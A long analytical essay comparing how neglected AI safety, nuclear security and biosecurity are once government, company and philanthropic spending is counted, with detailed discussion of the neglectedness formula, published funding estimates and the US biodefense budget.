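# Is AI safety still more neglected than nuclear security and biosecurity once government and company spending is counted?

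## What neglectedness means and what can be counted

Neglectedness measures how few resources a problem receives. Foundations and career advisers use it to choose between causes, reasoning that an extra dollar or researcher usually adds more where few others are at work. In debates about global catastrophes, people have long described AI safety, nuclear security and biosecurity as neglected, and have often called AI safety the most neglected of the three.

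Officials usually use "nuclear security" to mean guarding weapons and fissile material against theft. Writers on catastrophic risk use the term more broadly, for anything that makes nuclear war less likely, such as arms control, nonproliferation, crisis hotlines and safeguards against accidental launch. *Nuclear weapons*, a problem profile by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts the world's stock at about 12,000 warheads in nine states, down from roughly 70,000 in 1986. Governments own the weapons and pay for most of the work on the risk, while private donors support a small number of think tanks, researchers and campaigners.

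Biosecurity means preventing, detecting and containing dangerous outbreaks, whether they start naturally, in a laboratory accident or in an attack. It overlaps with public health because the same surveillance networks and vaccine factories help protect against both seasonal influenza and engineered pathogens.

AI safety is the youngest of the three fields. Its researchers try to make AI systems behave as developers and users intend, test them for dangerous abilities, and work out what rules companies and states should follow. Donors paid for much of the early work. Governments have since set up institutes, and frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable general AI models) run their own safety teams.

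### The formula

Holden Karnofsky developed the usual framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the project that became the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. It has three criteria: how important a problem is, how tractable it is, and how neglected. Owen Cotton-Barratt turned them into a formula in late 2014, as EA Forum's *ITN framework* recounts, and 80,000 Hours adopted his version with the labels scale, solvability and neglectedness. Each factor is a ratio:

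- scale (importance) = good done / % of the problem solved
- solvability (tractability) = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar (or extra person)

Multiply the three and the middle terms cancel, which leaves good done per extra dollar, the quantity a donor wants to know.

Neglectedness in this sense is the percentage by which one more dollar would increase a field's funding. If a field already receives R dollars a year, that increase is 100/R percent. A gift of $1 million enlarges a $10 million field by 10% and a $1 billion field by 0.1%. The result therefore depends directly on which spending an analyst includes in R.

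The usual reason for looking at the percentage increase in resources, rather than the dollar increase, is that returns diminish roughly logarithmically, so each doubling of resources produces about the same amount of progress. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* compares a problem that gets $1 billion a year with one that gets $10 billion. Doubling the funding costs $1 billion for the first and $10 billion for the second, for the same proportional progress. If the two problems are equal in scale and solvability, an extra dollar therefore achieves about ten times as much in the smaller field.

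The logarithmic rule is an approximation. Cotton-Barratt expects it to fail at the very start of a field, where returns may be higher than it predicts, and at the very end, where they may be lower. He cites one study of scientific contributors that found a logarithmic curve in mature fields but a square-root curve in new ones. If two fields both followed the same square-root curve, a tenfold gap in funding would give the smaller one an advantage of only about three to one. Because AI safety is a young field and nuclear security and biosecurity are old ones, a single curve may not fit all three.

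The essay *Against neglectedness* criticizes the formula itself. It argues that solvability is undefined for a problem nobody works on, because any effort is an infinite percentage increase. It also objects that the intermediate values don't affect the result once the terms cancel. The first objection has little force here, since all three fields have had money for years, and 80,000 Hours assumes that at least $1 million goes to any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise. The second is harder to dismiss. The terms cancel only if solvability and neglectedness use the same "resources", and people who argue about neglectedness alone have dropped solvability, the factor that would correct a badly chosen total.

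### The choices behind a total

The size of R depends first on whose spending is counted. Coefficient Giving has been a large funder of work on AI risk, and its wording on this has varied. In 2018, under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it preferred causes that get less attention from others, "particularly other major philanthropists", and a later article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review keeps that phrase. Its *Strategic Cause Selection* now lists "donors, businesses, and governments". *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024), an economics journal article by the organisation's managing director, instead counts "relevant" spending, broadly meaning money that targets the same problem through channels the funder might also use. This typically excludes private investment and basic research. She estimates relevant spending on lead poisoning at $10–15 million a year, and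 the funders she lists include the World Bank and the American and Swedish aid agencies, so even a donor's count of relevant spending can include public money.

There is a reasonable case for counting donors separately, because foundations can pay for lobbying, criticism of a government's own policy and unofficial talks between rivals, which a ministry is badly placed to fund. A field with a large public budget may therefore still have gaps that only donors can fill. But an analyst who counts only donors' money should also count only the part of the problem that this money can reach. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* requires this consistency, because defining the problem differently in each factor throws off the result.

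Most of the disagreement is over dual-purpose spending, which serves risk reduction and another aim at once, such as public health, deterrence or a saleable product. A hospital laboratory that can identify a new virus mostly tests for familiar ones. A missile-warning satellite lowers the chance of a launch on a false alarm and also supports a nuclear arsenal. Training that makes a chatbot follow instructions reduces some risks and pleases customers. 80,000 Hours separates "direct effort", by groups consciously focused on a problem, from "indirect effort", and usually scores only the direct kind. In its example, little money goes to anti-ageing research as such, but most progress against ageing probably comes from general biomedical research.

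80,000 Hours thinks the solvability score corrects for leaving indirect effort out of neglectedness. Suppose a field has $1 billion of direct effort and $9 billion of indirect effort that is just as useful. Doubling the direct effort raises the effective total by only a tenth, so the field gets a lower solvability score, and the final answer is about the same as if the analyst had counted all $10 billion. A claim that one field is more neglected than another lacks this correction because it doesn't take solvability into account.

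How a problem is defined can change its spending total just as much. The total for "pandemics" is far larger than the total for "engineered pandemics that could kill billions". 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to rate better than broad ones, and that a motivated analyst could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. Comparing a narrow AI problem with all of global health security would make AI look more neglected partly because it was defined more narrowly.

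Money that gives one country an edge in a nuclear war may not reduce the risk to everyone else, so some analysts discount a budget based on how much they think it helps against the worst outcomes. These discounts can be very large and rest on very little evidence. In a profile of catastrophic biological risks, Gregory Lewis cut spending "in the billions" to about $1 billion a year using what he called a "guesstimated" adjustment.

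Neglectedness can also be measured in units other than money. The 80,000 Hours scoring table lists annual spending, full-time staff and active supporters. Each row treats $100,000 a year as equivalent to one full-time worker. That may be tolerable for a charity, but it is a poor guide to a frontier lab, where salaries are high and a researcher may need a lot of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. The table has no column for compute, and neither payroll nor headcount would show whether a well-staffed safety team had too few chips.

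The last choice is the period over which to count spending. A yearly figure suits problems that need repeated work, such as supplying malaria nets, which wear out after two years. For a one-off solution such as a vaccine, 80,000 Hours holds that the relevant total is all past spending on the research. On that basis AI safety looks smaller than a comparison of current budgets would suggest, since a movement against nuclear war has existed since the 1950s. Counting expected future spending can change the answer again. One reader of Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the Right of Boom*, a report on what donors could do about nuclear war after the first weapon goes off, asked whether it should replace past spending, which is a fair question for any field whose budget is growing fast or might not last.

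### Four counting rules

Most published comparisons follow one of four rules, though not always explicitly. A philanthropic count includes only grants from foundations and private donors. A dedicated count includes spending from any source, but only on programmes whose sole stated purpose is to reduce the risk. A broad count includes spending from any source on every programme that has risk reduction among its purposes. A quality-adjusted count weights each dollar by how much the analyst thinks it reduces catastrophic risk.

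The table applies the first three rules to two fields. Every number in it is invented, and all the grants fund work whose only purpose is to reduce the risk.

| Invented spending per year, in $ million | Field A | Field B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grants from foundations and private donors | 40 | 200 |
| Government and company programmes, risk reduction only | 960 | 300 |
| Government and company programmes, dual-purpose | 7,000 | 300 |
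| Philanthropic count | 40 | 200 |
| Dedicated count | 1,000 | 500 |
| Broad count | 8,000 | 800 |

The same two fields rank differently depending on which spending is counted. Field A is five times more neglected than Field B on the philanthropic count, but Field B is ten times more neglected than Field A on the broad count. An extra $1 million would increase the philanthropic total by 2.5% for A and 0.5% for B, and the broad total by 0.0125% for A and 0.125% for B.

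B is also ahead on the dedicated count, but only by a factor of two. In the 80,000 Hours scoring system, a tenfold difference is worth two points, so a twofold difference is worth about 0.6. The organisation treats a gap of three points or less in the summed score as a close call and is reasonably confident only when the gap is at least four points, which is equivalent to a hundredfold difference. By that standard, even the tenfold gap on the broad count would not settle which field should get the next dollar unless B also scored higher on scale or solvability.

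A quality-adjusted count could rank either A or B as more neglected. If grants get full weight, other dedicated programmes half weight and dual-purpose programmes a tenth, A comes to $1,220 million and B to $380 million. An analyst who thinks poorly of government programmes might instead give other dedicated programmes a tenth and dual-purpose programmes a hundredth. The totals would then be $206 million for A and $233 million for B, making A slightly more neglected again. The ranking therefore depends on the weights, which have less evidence behind them than any other part of the calculation.

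Gaps this large between rules do occur in practice. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending in the nuclear field at roughly $1 billion after quality adjustment and at about $30 million when only philanthropy is counted. The first figure is more than thirty times the second.

### Neglected compared with what

Even with an agreed total, "neglected" can express three different comparisons, and writers slide between them.

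One comparison is between fields, such as whether AI safety receives less money than nuclear security or biosecurity. Under a given counting rule, the answer depends only on the totals, not on anyone's view of how large the risks are.

Another way to judge neglectedness is to compare spending with what the problem warrants. Coefficient Giving notes that cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but draws about 100 times as much research funding, so tuberculosis research gets about one-twelfth as much per death. Oehlsen uses a similar ratio for lead poisoning. She puts philanthropic spending on it at 45 cents for each year of healthy life lost, roughly a hundredth of her figure for malaria and tuberculosis.

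The denominator comes from mortality data for diseases, but from judgement for catastrophes that have never happened, and those judgements vary widely. 80,000 Hours reports estimates of the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century that run from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. For a biological catastrophe that leads to extinction, its *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* cites figures from above 1 in 10,000 to potentially 1 in 100. With ranges this wide, someone who thinks AI is by far the largest danger can consistently call AI safety underfunded even after its budget has overtaken those of nuclear security and biosecurity. That would be a claim about how much spending the risk warrants, and would not show that AI safety gets less than the other two fields.

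The remaining comparison is between spending on safety and spending on the activity that creates the risk, such as AI safety budgets against what companies spend on building more capable models, or arms-control budgets against the cost of nuclear arsenals. This ratio can worsen while the field grows. For example, if safety spending doubles and development spending quadruples, the ratio halves. The ratio is some evidence of whether precautions are keeping pace with development. However, it doesn't measure neglectedness as the formula defines it, because money spent on building models is not a resource devoted to making them safe. In the formula, faster development instead makes the problem larger or harder to solve. The ratio also doesn't apply as well to biosecurity, because laboratories create some of the risk but pandemics also arise naturally, with no spending to compare against.

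## Published estimates for the three fields since 2017

The best-known totals for AI safety spending come from people in or near effective altruism, a movement that compares causes by how much good a donation or a career would do in each. Their estimates rise from about $9 million for 2017 to as much as $300 million for 2022. Part of the increase is growth in spending, and part comes from counting funders and activities that earlier estimates left out.

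### AI safety

The Centre for Effective Altruism published the $9 million figure in a post on how funding had changed since 2014. It described the figure as total spending on AI safety, so this is a dedicated count. 80,000 Hours used Open Philanthropy's grants database to estimate that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. This is a partial philanthropic count because it covers only one group of donors. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord wrote that between $10 million and $50 million went to reducing AI risk in 2020. He specified what the money was for but not who spent it, so his estimate is closest to a dedicated count, but the range is too wide to tell whether spending had risen or fallen since 2019. Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, published by 80,000 Hours in 2022, estimated about $50 million for 2020, the top of Ord's range.

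The donors in the 2019 estimate gave over four times what the Centre had found for the whole field two years earlier, so spending grew unless one of the figures is badly wrong. Grant databases can overstate spending in a single year, though, because Open Philanthropy often funds several years at once. In 2021, for example, it gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI $11 million to cover five years.

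The estimates of $200 million and $300 million come from a forum discussion of what it would take for AI safety to stop being neglected. One participant thought that tens of millions, the figure 80,000 Hours was then using, was far too low, and listed the spending for 2022 from memory and public grant pages:

- about $78 million in Open Philanthropy grants, to academics, research nonprofits and others
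- about $5 million from EA Funds, which pools smaller donations
- perhaps $100 million from the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, leaving out FTX's investment in the AI company Anthropic
- about $50 million for the safety teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind

The participant gave $200 million as a lower bound, though the items add up to about $233 million. An Open Philanthropy staff member then proposed counting part of the funder's spending on longtermist community-building, meaning programmes that recruit and support people who want to protect future generations. Those grants and the AI safety grants together came to about $155 million in 2022. The staff member took 75% of that sum "at a whim", which gave $115 million for Open Philanthropy alone, and the thread's total estimate rose to roughly $300 million.

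The $100 million for FTX is the least reliable figure in the participant's list. The exchange went bankrupt in November 2022, and recipients had to return many of the grants made after 11 August. In a 2023 tally of individual grants, the FTX fund's grants for AI safety total about $32 million by August 2022, which may overstate what recipients kept. Using $32 million instead lowers the list's total to about $165 million.

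The 2023 tally uses a different method but reaches a similar total, around $150 million for 2022. It covers only research on risks from advanced AI, not work on privacy, fairness or disinformation. It includes $73 million from Open Philanthropy, $7 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (mostly the money of the investor Jaan Tallinn), $5 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, and the $32 million from FTX. Companies add another $32 million, and academics, individual donors and members of a giving pledge add about $1 million each.

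Two of those entries could be much larger. The company figure of $19–54 million comes from multiplying guessed team sizes by guessed salaries and doubling the result for overheads. The tally's compiler considered it conservative, because a frontier lab probably spends far more on compute than the nonprofits used as a guide to overheads. The $1 million for academia is a best guess, with an upper bound of $64 million. An earlier estimate had put the academic contribution level with that of all effective altruist donors, on the grounds that universities do so much related work, such as research on robustness and transparency, that the total is large even after a heavy discount. AI safety therefore has the dual-purpose problem too, although people usually treat it as having no dual-purpose spending.

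The clearest measure of growth compares spending by the same group of donors. Effective altruist donors roughly doubled their spending, from about $40 million in 2019 to about $85 million in 2022, excluding FTX. Most of the remaining difference between that and $200 million or $300 million consists of FTX money that didn't last, company teams that the 2019 estimate never covered, and community-building. Wider coverage also raised the total in a later comparison of AI and nuclear risk. The analyst started with $79.8 million for AI safety, then noticed that this excluded companies and raised it to $114 million, a 43% increase with no new spending.

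These are the most recent itemised totals, and they are old. They contain almost no government money. The 2023 tally includes a $20 million US National Science Foundation research programme, spread over 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy. In its current profile of the problem, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, 80,000 Hours uses headcounts to argue that the field is neglected (it guesses "a few thousand people"), so the profile cannot be compared directly with those of the other two fields, which use dollars. Its nuclear profile still mentions at least $50 million of philanthropic spending on preventing an AI-related catastrophe, but that figure excludes companies and governments.

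### When AI safety would stop being relatively neglected

Another participant in the forum discussion tried to work out a threshold, starting from 80,000 Hours' figures at the time of tens of millions of quality-adjusted dollars a year for AI safety and roughly $1 billion for the worst biological risks. The participant also noted the other commenters' estimate of about $300 million for AI.

Under the logarithmic rule, the value of an extra dollar is a field's combined importance and tractability divided by the funding it already receives. If AI safety scores ten times as high as biosecurity on importance and tractability combined, and biosecurity receives $1 billion a year, an extra dollar does equal good in both fields once AI safety receives $10 billion a year. If AI safety scores a hundred times as high, that figure rises to $100 billion. The participant had looked into the arguments for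 a difference of more than a hundredfold and didn't find them convincing.

The participant set a lower threshold for individuals choosing a career. In the tenfold case, once AI safety spending reached $1 billion a year, the participant thought a "moderate comparative advantage" in biosecurity should be enough for a generally talented person to choose that field. This threshold seems too low. If each field received $1 billion a year, AI safety would still be ten times as valuable at the margin, so the person would need to be about ten times as good at biosecurity work, which few people would call a moderate advantage.

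The result of the same formula depends heavily on the AI total. If AI safety spending is $50 million and the field has a tenfold advantage in importance and tractability, an extra dollar there does 200 times as much good as one in biosecurity. At $300 million, it does about 33 times as much, and the difference in spending accounts for only a factor of 3.3. The two totals are also not directly comparable, because the $1 billion for biosecurity is what remained after a large discount for quality, while the $300 million for AI safety was not discounted. Discounting the AI total as well would widen the gap. The participant also warned that the thresholds assume biosecurity spending stays at its current level.

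Others in the discussion rejected the whole approach. One wanted to compare AI safety with climate policy or the US defence establishment, where governments spend hundreds of billions of dollars. By that standard, all three fields are neglected. Another advised dropping the concept of neglectedness for AI safety, because whatever makes the field less neglected may also make it more tractable. Money and political attention, for example, can make projects possible that a small field could not attempt.

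### Biosecurity

Published estimates of annual biosecurity spending range from $1 billion to $130 billion, and differing definitions account for nearly all of the gap. The lowest is Lewis's quality-adjusted estimate, which was previously the main figure in the 80,000 Hours profile. The profile now leads with unadjusted spending. It reports that US biodefence spending grew from an estimated $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion in 2026, and cites an April 2024 estimate of around $130 billion for preventing and mitigating disease outbreaks worldwide.

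Lewis's $1 billion estimate still appears in an endnote, with the explanation that most of it comes from work that is not explicitly aimed at global catastrophic biological risks but is especially useful against them. The estimate therefore counts a broad range of spending at a steep discount. The AI safety totals mainly count grants and teams whose stated purpose is safety. A comparable AI estimate would have to add a discounted share of ordinary work on software security, model reliability and technology regulation.

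80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of its career guide, puts philanthropic spending on pandemic prevention at $1 billion a year and total spending aimed at the worst pandemics at "probably under $10 billion". This $1 billion is unrelated to Lewis's $1 billion estimate. If donors gave that much for catastrophic risks in particular, they would account for all of Lewis's estimate, leaving nothing from governments, so most of the donor money presumably goes to pandemic preparedness in general.

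Despite these changes, the organisation still thinks AI safety is more neglected than biosecurity, although it thinks AI safety became somewhat less neglected when interest in it took off in 2023. The figures support this, but the size of the gap depends on which estimates are compared. Lewis's $1 billion is three to seven times the 2022 estimates for AI safety, and the $130 billion is several hundred times them.

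### Nuclear security

For years, 80,000 Hours estimated in its profile that quality-adjusted spending on nuclear risk was $1–10 billion a year. According to a footnote, governments and others probably spent $10 billion or more on preventing nuclear war, but the organisation lowered the figure because much of the spending protected one country and did little to make the use of nuclear weapons less likely in general.

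The analyst who counted $114 million for AI safety used this range for nuclear spending, treating it as a lognormal distribution with 90% of its probability between $1 billion and $10 billion and a mean of $4.04 billion. By that estimate, nuclear risk received about 35 times as much as AI risk. A critic replied that the 80,000 Hours numbers were "entirely made up", with no source and no attempt to justify them. The critic added that someone using equally loose methods could reach billions for AI as well, by including the officials who regulate technology and draft AI laws. Another commenter complained about what such totals contain, because the largest entry under nuclear issues in one index of peace and security grants paid for storing spent reactor fuel in Maryland.

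The analyst replied by pointing to the footnote and to the profile's passage on who works on the problem. In that passage, 80,000 Hours reasons that some fraction of all diplomacy, intelligence and military work in the nuclear states goes towards avoiding nuclear war, likely billions of dollars in each country, and that the US weapons budget of tens of billions must include some money for control, safety and the accurate detection of attacks. The analyst also noted that $4.04 billion was under 5% of the $82.9 billion spent on maintaining and modernising nuclear weapons in 2022. The reply gives a rationale for the range but doesn't answer the complaint, because neither the "some fraction" nor the discount is based on data. The analyst mostly agreed about AI regulation, and expected government spending to become significant within years or decades.

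The critic and the analyst disagreed more deeply about whether a government total matters to a donor. The critic thought obvious projects in nuclear risk weren't being done because they lacked donors. The analyst suspected hidden reasons, since governments with that much money could have funded those projects if they were any good. The critic then relied on the usual argument for counting donors separately, that a government won't pay people to challenge or lobby it. That argument gives little reason to count donors separately for research or technical work, which a ministry could easily fund.

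Neither of them thought the dispute would overturn the analyst's conclusion that AI was the better target. The analyst assumed that the yearly extinction risk from AI was about 1.7 million times that from nuclear war, so it hardly matters to the comparison whether nuclear spending is $1 billion or $10 billion.

80,000 Hours has since replaced the range with a single figure. The new text must date from between 2024 and February 2026, because it cites forecasts from 2024 and treats the expiry of the New START treaty in February 2026 as still to come. 80,000 Hours guesses that governments spend "something like $10 billion" on reducing nuclear risk, but counts this as $1 billion because most of the effort goes to counter-terrorism and nonproliferation and little to preventing a war between nuclear powers. This time it lists programmes, but those that reduce risk come to less than $4 billion,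 even with the whole budget of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency included. The rest of the $10 billion has to represent spending by China, Russia and everyone else, whose budgets are opaque.

The organisation says it is extremely uncertain, and that it finds $1 billion reasonable for nuclear security partly because the figure is similar to its guess for pandemic prevention. The two figures are therefore not independent, and their agreement is not evidence that the fields are equally neglected. One forum writer had used the geometric mean of the old range, about $3 billion, to suggest that catastrophic pandemics were three times as neglected as nuclear war. The revision removed that gap, although no programme had lost money.

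The estimate of philanthropic spending on nuclear risk has also fallen. The older profile put it at $57–190 million in 2021, and the current one gives about $30 million in its summary and $35 million in the main text. A large funder's departure accounts for only part of the drop.

The table compares the three fields by counting rule. All the figures come from 80,000 Hours except the $150 million for AI safety, which is the sum of the 2022 entries in the 2023 tally.

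| Published figure, per year | AI safety | Biosecurity | Nuclear security |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Donors only | at least $50 million | about $1 billion | $30–35 million |
| All payers, spending aimed at the risk | about $150 million | probably under $10 billion | about $10 billion |
| Quality-adjusted | tens of millions (older figure) | about $1 billion | about $1 billion |

Counting only donors' money, nuclear security is more neglected than AI safety. AI safety has by far the smallest total once government and company spending is included, but its figures are also the oldest in the table. The estimates also differ in scope, since the biosecurity donor figure covers pandemic prevention in general while the AI figure covers only catastrophic risks.

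### How much spending the risk would justify

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, the economist Charles Jones asks what people should be willing to pay to lower the risk, rather than what they pay now. One of his inputs is the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people accept or pay for small changes in their risk of dying. He sets it at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US output per head.

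Willingness to pay sets only an upper limit on spending, because the right amount also depends on how much the money would reduce the risk, which is much harder to estimate than the value of a life. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarizes Jones as concluding that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile. For the United States, that would be about $300 billion, roughly 2,000 times the 2022 estimate of AI safety spending worldwide.

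A rough calculation shows why Jones's estimate is so high. One percent of US GDP is about $900 per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, that spending is worthwhile when it lowers each person's chance of dying by at least 0.009 percentage points. If the risk is 1%, each year's spending would have to remove slightly less than one-hundredth of it. Someone who thinks that is achievable should accept a figure like Jones's. He notes that counting future generations would raise it.

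Other economists reach even higher numbers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares a world with risky transformative AI to one where the same prosperity is certain but people give up a share of consumption every year, forever. The model assumes a 3% annual discount rate and 30% annual growth from AI. Even with risk inputs of 1%, which the paper matches to the low estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption. However, this figure is for removing the risk entirely, which no amount of safety spending could guarantee.

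Critics have raised two objections to reading Jones's paper as a case for more funding. The first is that spending can pass his test and still be far from the best use of the money, because the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends programmes that save a life for roughly $5,000, about 2,000 times less than the value Jones places on a life. The second is that the money might do harm. People who work on AI risk often accuse one another of making it worse, and one reader worried that $100 billion a year, badly directed, could leave the world less safe than no spending at all.

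Jones estimates how much spending the risk from AI warrants. His figure doesn't depend on how much nuclear security or biosecurity receives, so it cannot rank the three fields by neglectedness. Showing that AI safety is more underfunded than the other two would require the same calculation for each of them, and the outcome isn't obvious. 80,000 Hours puts a person's chance of dying in a nuclear war at about 1%. At $10 million per life, removing that risk would also be worth $100,000 per person, though that estimate covers the period to the end of the century.

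## The United States biodefense budget

The United States has no single biodefense budget. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018), departments request money separately, and congressional subcommittees fund the programmes in their own areas without considering overall biodefense spending. Calculating a national total requires searching the departments' budgets, choosing which programmes count as biodefense, and deciding how much of each to include.

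*Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013), part of a yearly series of articles, reports that the president's 2014 budget request included $6.69 billion for civilian biodefense. Programmes with no other aim made up $835 million, or 12%. The remaining 88% was for programmes that also served public health, basic science, disaster response or some other purpose. Counting these broader programmes makes the total eight times the dedicated amount.

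### Sorting programmes by purpose

Sell and Watson worked from the budget documents of nine departments and agencies, and asked officials about details. They included programmes solely about biodefense and those with significant biodefense goals. They left out general disaster programmes whose descriptions didn't mention biodefense, money solely for pandemic influenza, and military programmes with no civilian use.

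They then sorted the remaining programmes into two groups. Solely biodefense programmes dealt entirely with preventing, preparing for or mitigating deliberate biological threats to civilians. The second group had several purposes, but each programme in it had at least one major element specifically about improving biodefense.

Each count includes either all of a programme's budget or none of it. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) had $1.33 billion for a research programme that develops drugs and vaccines against bioweapons and also studies how infections and immunity work in general. The dedicated count of $835 million includes none of that money, though some of it clearly paid for biodefense. The broad count of $6.69 billion includes the full $255 million for the Hospital Preparedness Program, which helps hospitals take in a sudden rush of patients after any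 kind of disaster. The dedicated count therefore understates biodefense spending, and the broad count overstates it.

Six items make up the $835 million:

- $306 million for Cooperative Biological Engagement, a Pentagon programme that supports laboratories and joint research abroad
- $250 million for Project BioShield, which buys drugs and vaccines for use after an attack
- $159 million for Homeland Security work on detection, threat assessment and recovery, including the running of a national biodefense laboratory
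- $91 million for BioWatch, which tries to detect biological agents early
- $25 million for a military research programme on biological warfare defence
- $5 million for a trial in which postal workers deliver medicines

Even this list depends on judgement, because an analyst could reasonably classify its largest item as dual-purpose. Sell and Watson describe that item as a programme against dangerous pathogens and "other emerging infectious disease risks", and its work includes public health laboratories overseas. Reclassifying it would leave $529 million of dedicated spending, or 8% of the total.

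The word "deliberate" in the definition affects the dedicated count more than any single programme does. The $835 million is a dedicated count for someone worried about bioterrorism, but it is too narrow for someone worried about a catastrophic pandemic from any source. Preparing for natural outbreaks would then be part of the main purpose, so the dedicated count would also include much of the other 88%, along with the influenza money that Sell and Watson left out altogether.

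The dedicated share also changes for reasons that have little to do with policy. Congress gave BioShield $2.18 billion in 2009 to use over five years, and the dedicated share rose to 34% that year and fell to 8% the next. Franco and Sell put it at about 10% in the 2013 request ($574 million of $5.54 billion). Without the new BioShield money, the 2014 share would have been 9%. Officials also moved $304 million of the earlier BioShield money to NIAID and $137 million to pandemic influenza, after the dedicated count had already recorded it as solely biodefense.

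The broad total has similar problems. Homeland Security's part nearly tripled in the 2014 request, to $1.05 billion, almost entirely to build one laboratory for animal diseases, some of which can infect people. Training money for the National Guard teams that respond to attacks with weapons of mass destruction rose from $38 million in 2012 to $164 million in 2013 because the Army moved ten other response units into the same budget line.

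Over fourteen years the series recorded $78.8 billion, of which $13.9 billion was solely for biodefense. The total seems to count some money twice, since it includes both BioShield's original appropriations and the later budgets of an agency partly funded by BioShield transfers. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*, an article on the role of medicines in security policy, describes this total as about $79 billion of investment in "civilian biodefense research" since 2001, but much of the money Sell and Watson counted paid for hospital preparedness, state health departments and stockpiled medicines rather than research.

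The series later widened its scope. *Federal Funding for Health Security in FY2016* (Boddie, Sell and Watson, 2015) covered five areas: biodefense, radiological and nuclear programmes, chemical programmes, pandemic influenza and emerging diseases, and preparedness for multiple hazards. This wider scope makes the new overall total much larger than the old one.

### The government's own crosscut

For years, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the president's budget request, gave Congress no analysis of biodefense spending across the government. A defence law for fiscal 2021 required one every year from fiscal 2023. The result was a budget crosscut, a report that adds up what all departments spend on one purpose.

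The Office of Management and Budget's first *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023) put the fiscal 2023 request at $11.27 billion across 16 departments and agencies. The Department of Health and Human Services accounted for 59% of it, the Pentagon 15% and the US Agency for International Development 11%. Congress had provided $12.06 billion the year before. The total leaves out classified programmes and emergency COVID-19 money.

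It also leaves out $88.2 billion that the White House requested separately for pandemic preparedness over five years. Adding one-fifth of that would have raised the 2023 total to about $29 billion. However, the $88.2 billion was only a request, and ASPR's *FY 2025 President's Request*, a budget summary from the health department's preparedness agency, shows no funding of this kind reaching the agency in 2023 or 2024.

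For dual-purpose programmes, OMB officials estimated what percentage of the work was biodefense and counted that share of the budget. If a laboratory network cost $100 million and officials judged that 40% of its work was biodefense, OMB would count $40 million. Sell and Watson would put all $100 million in their broad count and nothing in their dedicated one. OMB's method represents mixed programmes more fairly, but the crosscut doesn't include the percentages, so nobody outside the government can check them or try different ones. The crosscut also has no separate total for programmes that are solely about biodefense, so it can't provide a newer figure to replace the $835 million.

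Most of the increase from $6.69 billion to $11.27 billion can't be counted as growth in biodefense spending. About $1.5 billion of it comes from departments and agencies that Sell and Watson didn't cover. OMB also included general pandemic preparedness, and neither total is adjusted for inflation.

The crosscut also divides the money by function, with $5.86 billion for preparedness, $1.21 billion for response, $635 million for surveillance and detection, and $264 million for prevention. Another $2.9 billion, a quarter of the total, has no category. Where a programme served several functions, OMB split its money equally between them, which is simple but doesn't reflect what the programme does.

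OMB's summary lists prevention as 6% of the request, but the $264 million in its own table is only 2%, or 3% excluding uncategorised money. The lower figure is close to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's finding, in its review of the 2008 budget, that prevention had received less than 2% of federal funding related to bioweapons since 2001. The two reviews define their categories differently, so the similarity may be partly coincidence, but in both, most of the money is for preparing to respond to an outbreak or attack once it has begun.

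OMB promised better categories in later editions. The law still requires an analysis with each budget request, but no later edition appears to be public, so the best official total is more than three years old. In a report carried by The Republic of Agora (2026), a working group was still asking for a White House office that would give Congress an integrated plan for biodefense investment.

### ASPR in 2026

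For a current figure, the closest substitute is the budget of the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of the health department that develops, buys and stores medical countermeasures. A medical countermeasure is a vaccine, drug or test for use in a health emergency. In its operating plan for fiscal 2026, ASPR has $3.69 billion:

- $1.05 billion for the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to take products through late trials and approval
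- $1 billion for the Strategic National Stockpile
- $850 million for Project BioShield
- $308 million for pandemic influenza
- $485 million for operations, including $240 million in grants for hospital preparedness

Congress has actually provided this money, so the figure is firmer evidence than the two larger totals, which are requests. But it covers only part of the government's effort, because it excludes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Pentagon. ASPR's budget is 2% higher than in 2023, before adjusting for inflation. 80,000 Hours' figure of $27 billion for US biodefence in 2026 is more than twice the crosscut's total. Since ASPR's budget has barely grown, a wider definition probably explains more of that gap than new spending does.

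Few of ASPR's budget lines are explicitly for pandemics. BARDA's budget includes $10 million for "Disease X", the usual name for a serious disease that nobody has identified yet. According to GHTC's *March budget madness*, a post by a coalition that promotes global health research, Congress told BARDA to set aside at least that much for tools against viral families with pandemic potential. Another $10 million line is called "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense". ASPR had asked for $400 million in new money under the same description in its *FY 2024 President’s Request*.

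Including pandemic influenza, these lines total $328 million, or 9% of ASPR's budget. That is about twice the $150 million estimate for AI safety worldwide in 2022, though the years differ and AI safety spending has probably grown since. Selecting lines by name also leaves out much of BARDA's other work and part of the stockpile, which would be useful in a pandemic too.

### What a stated need can prove

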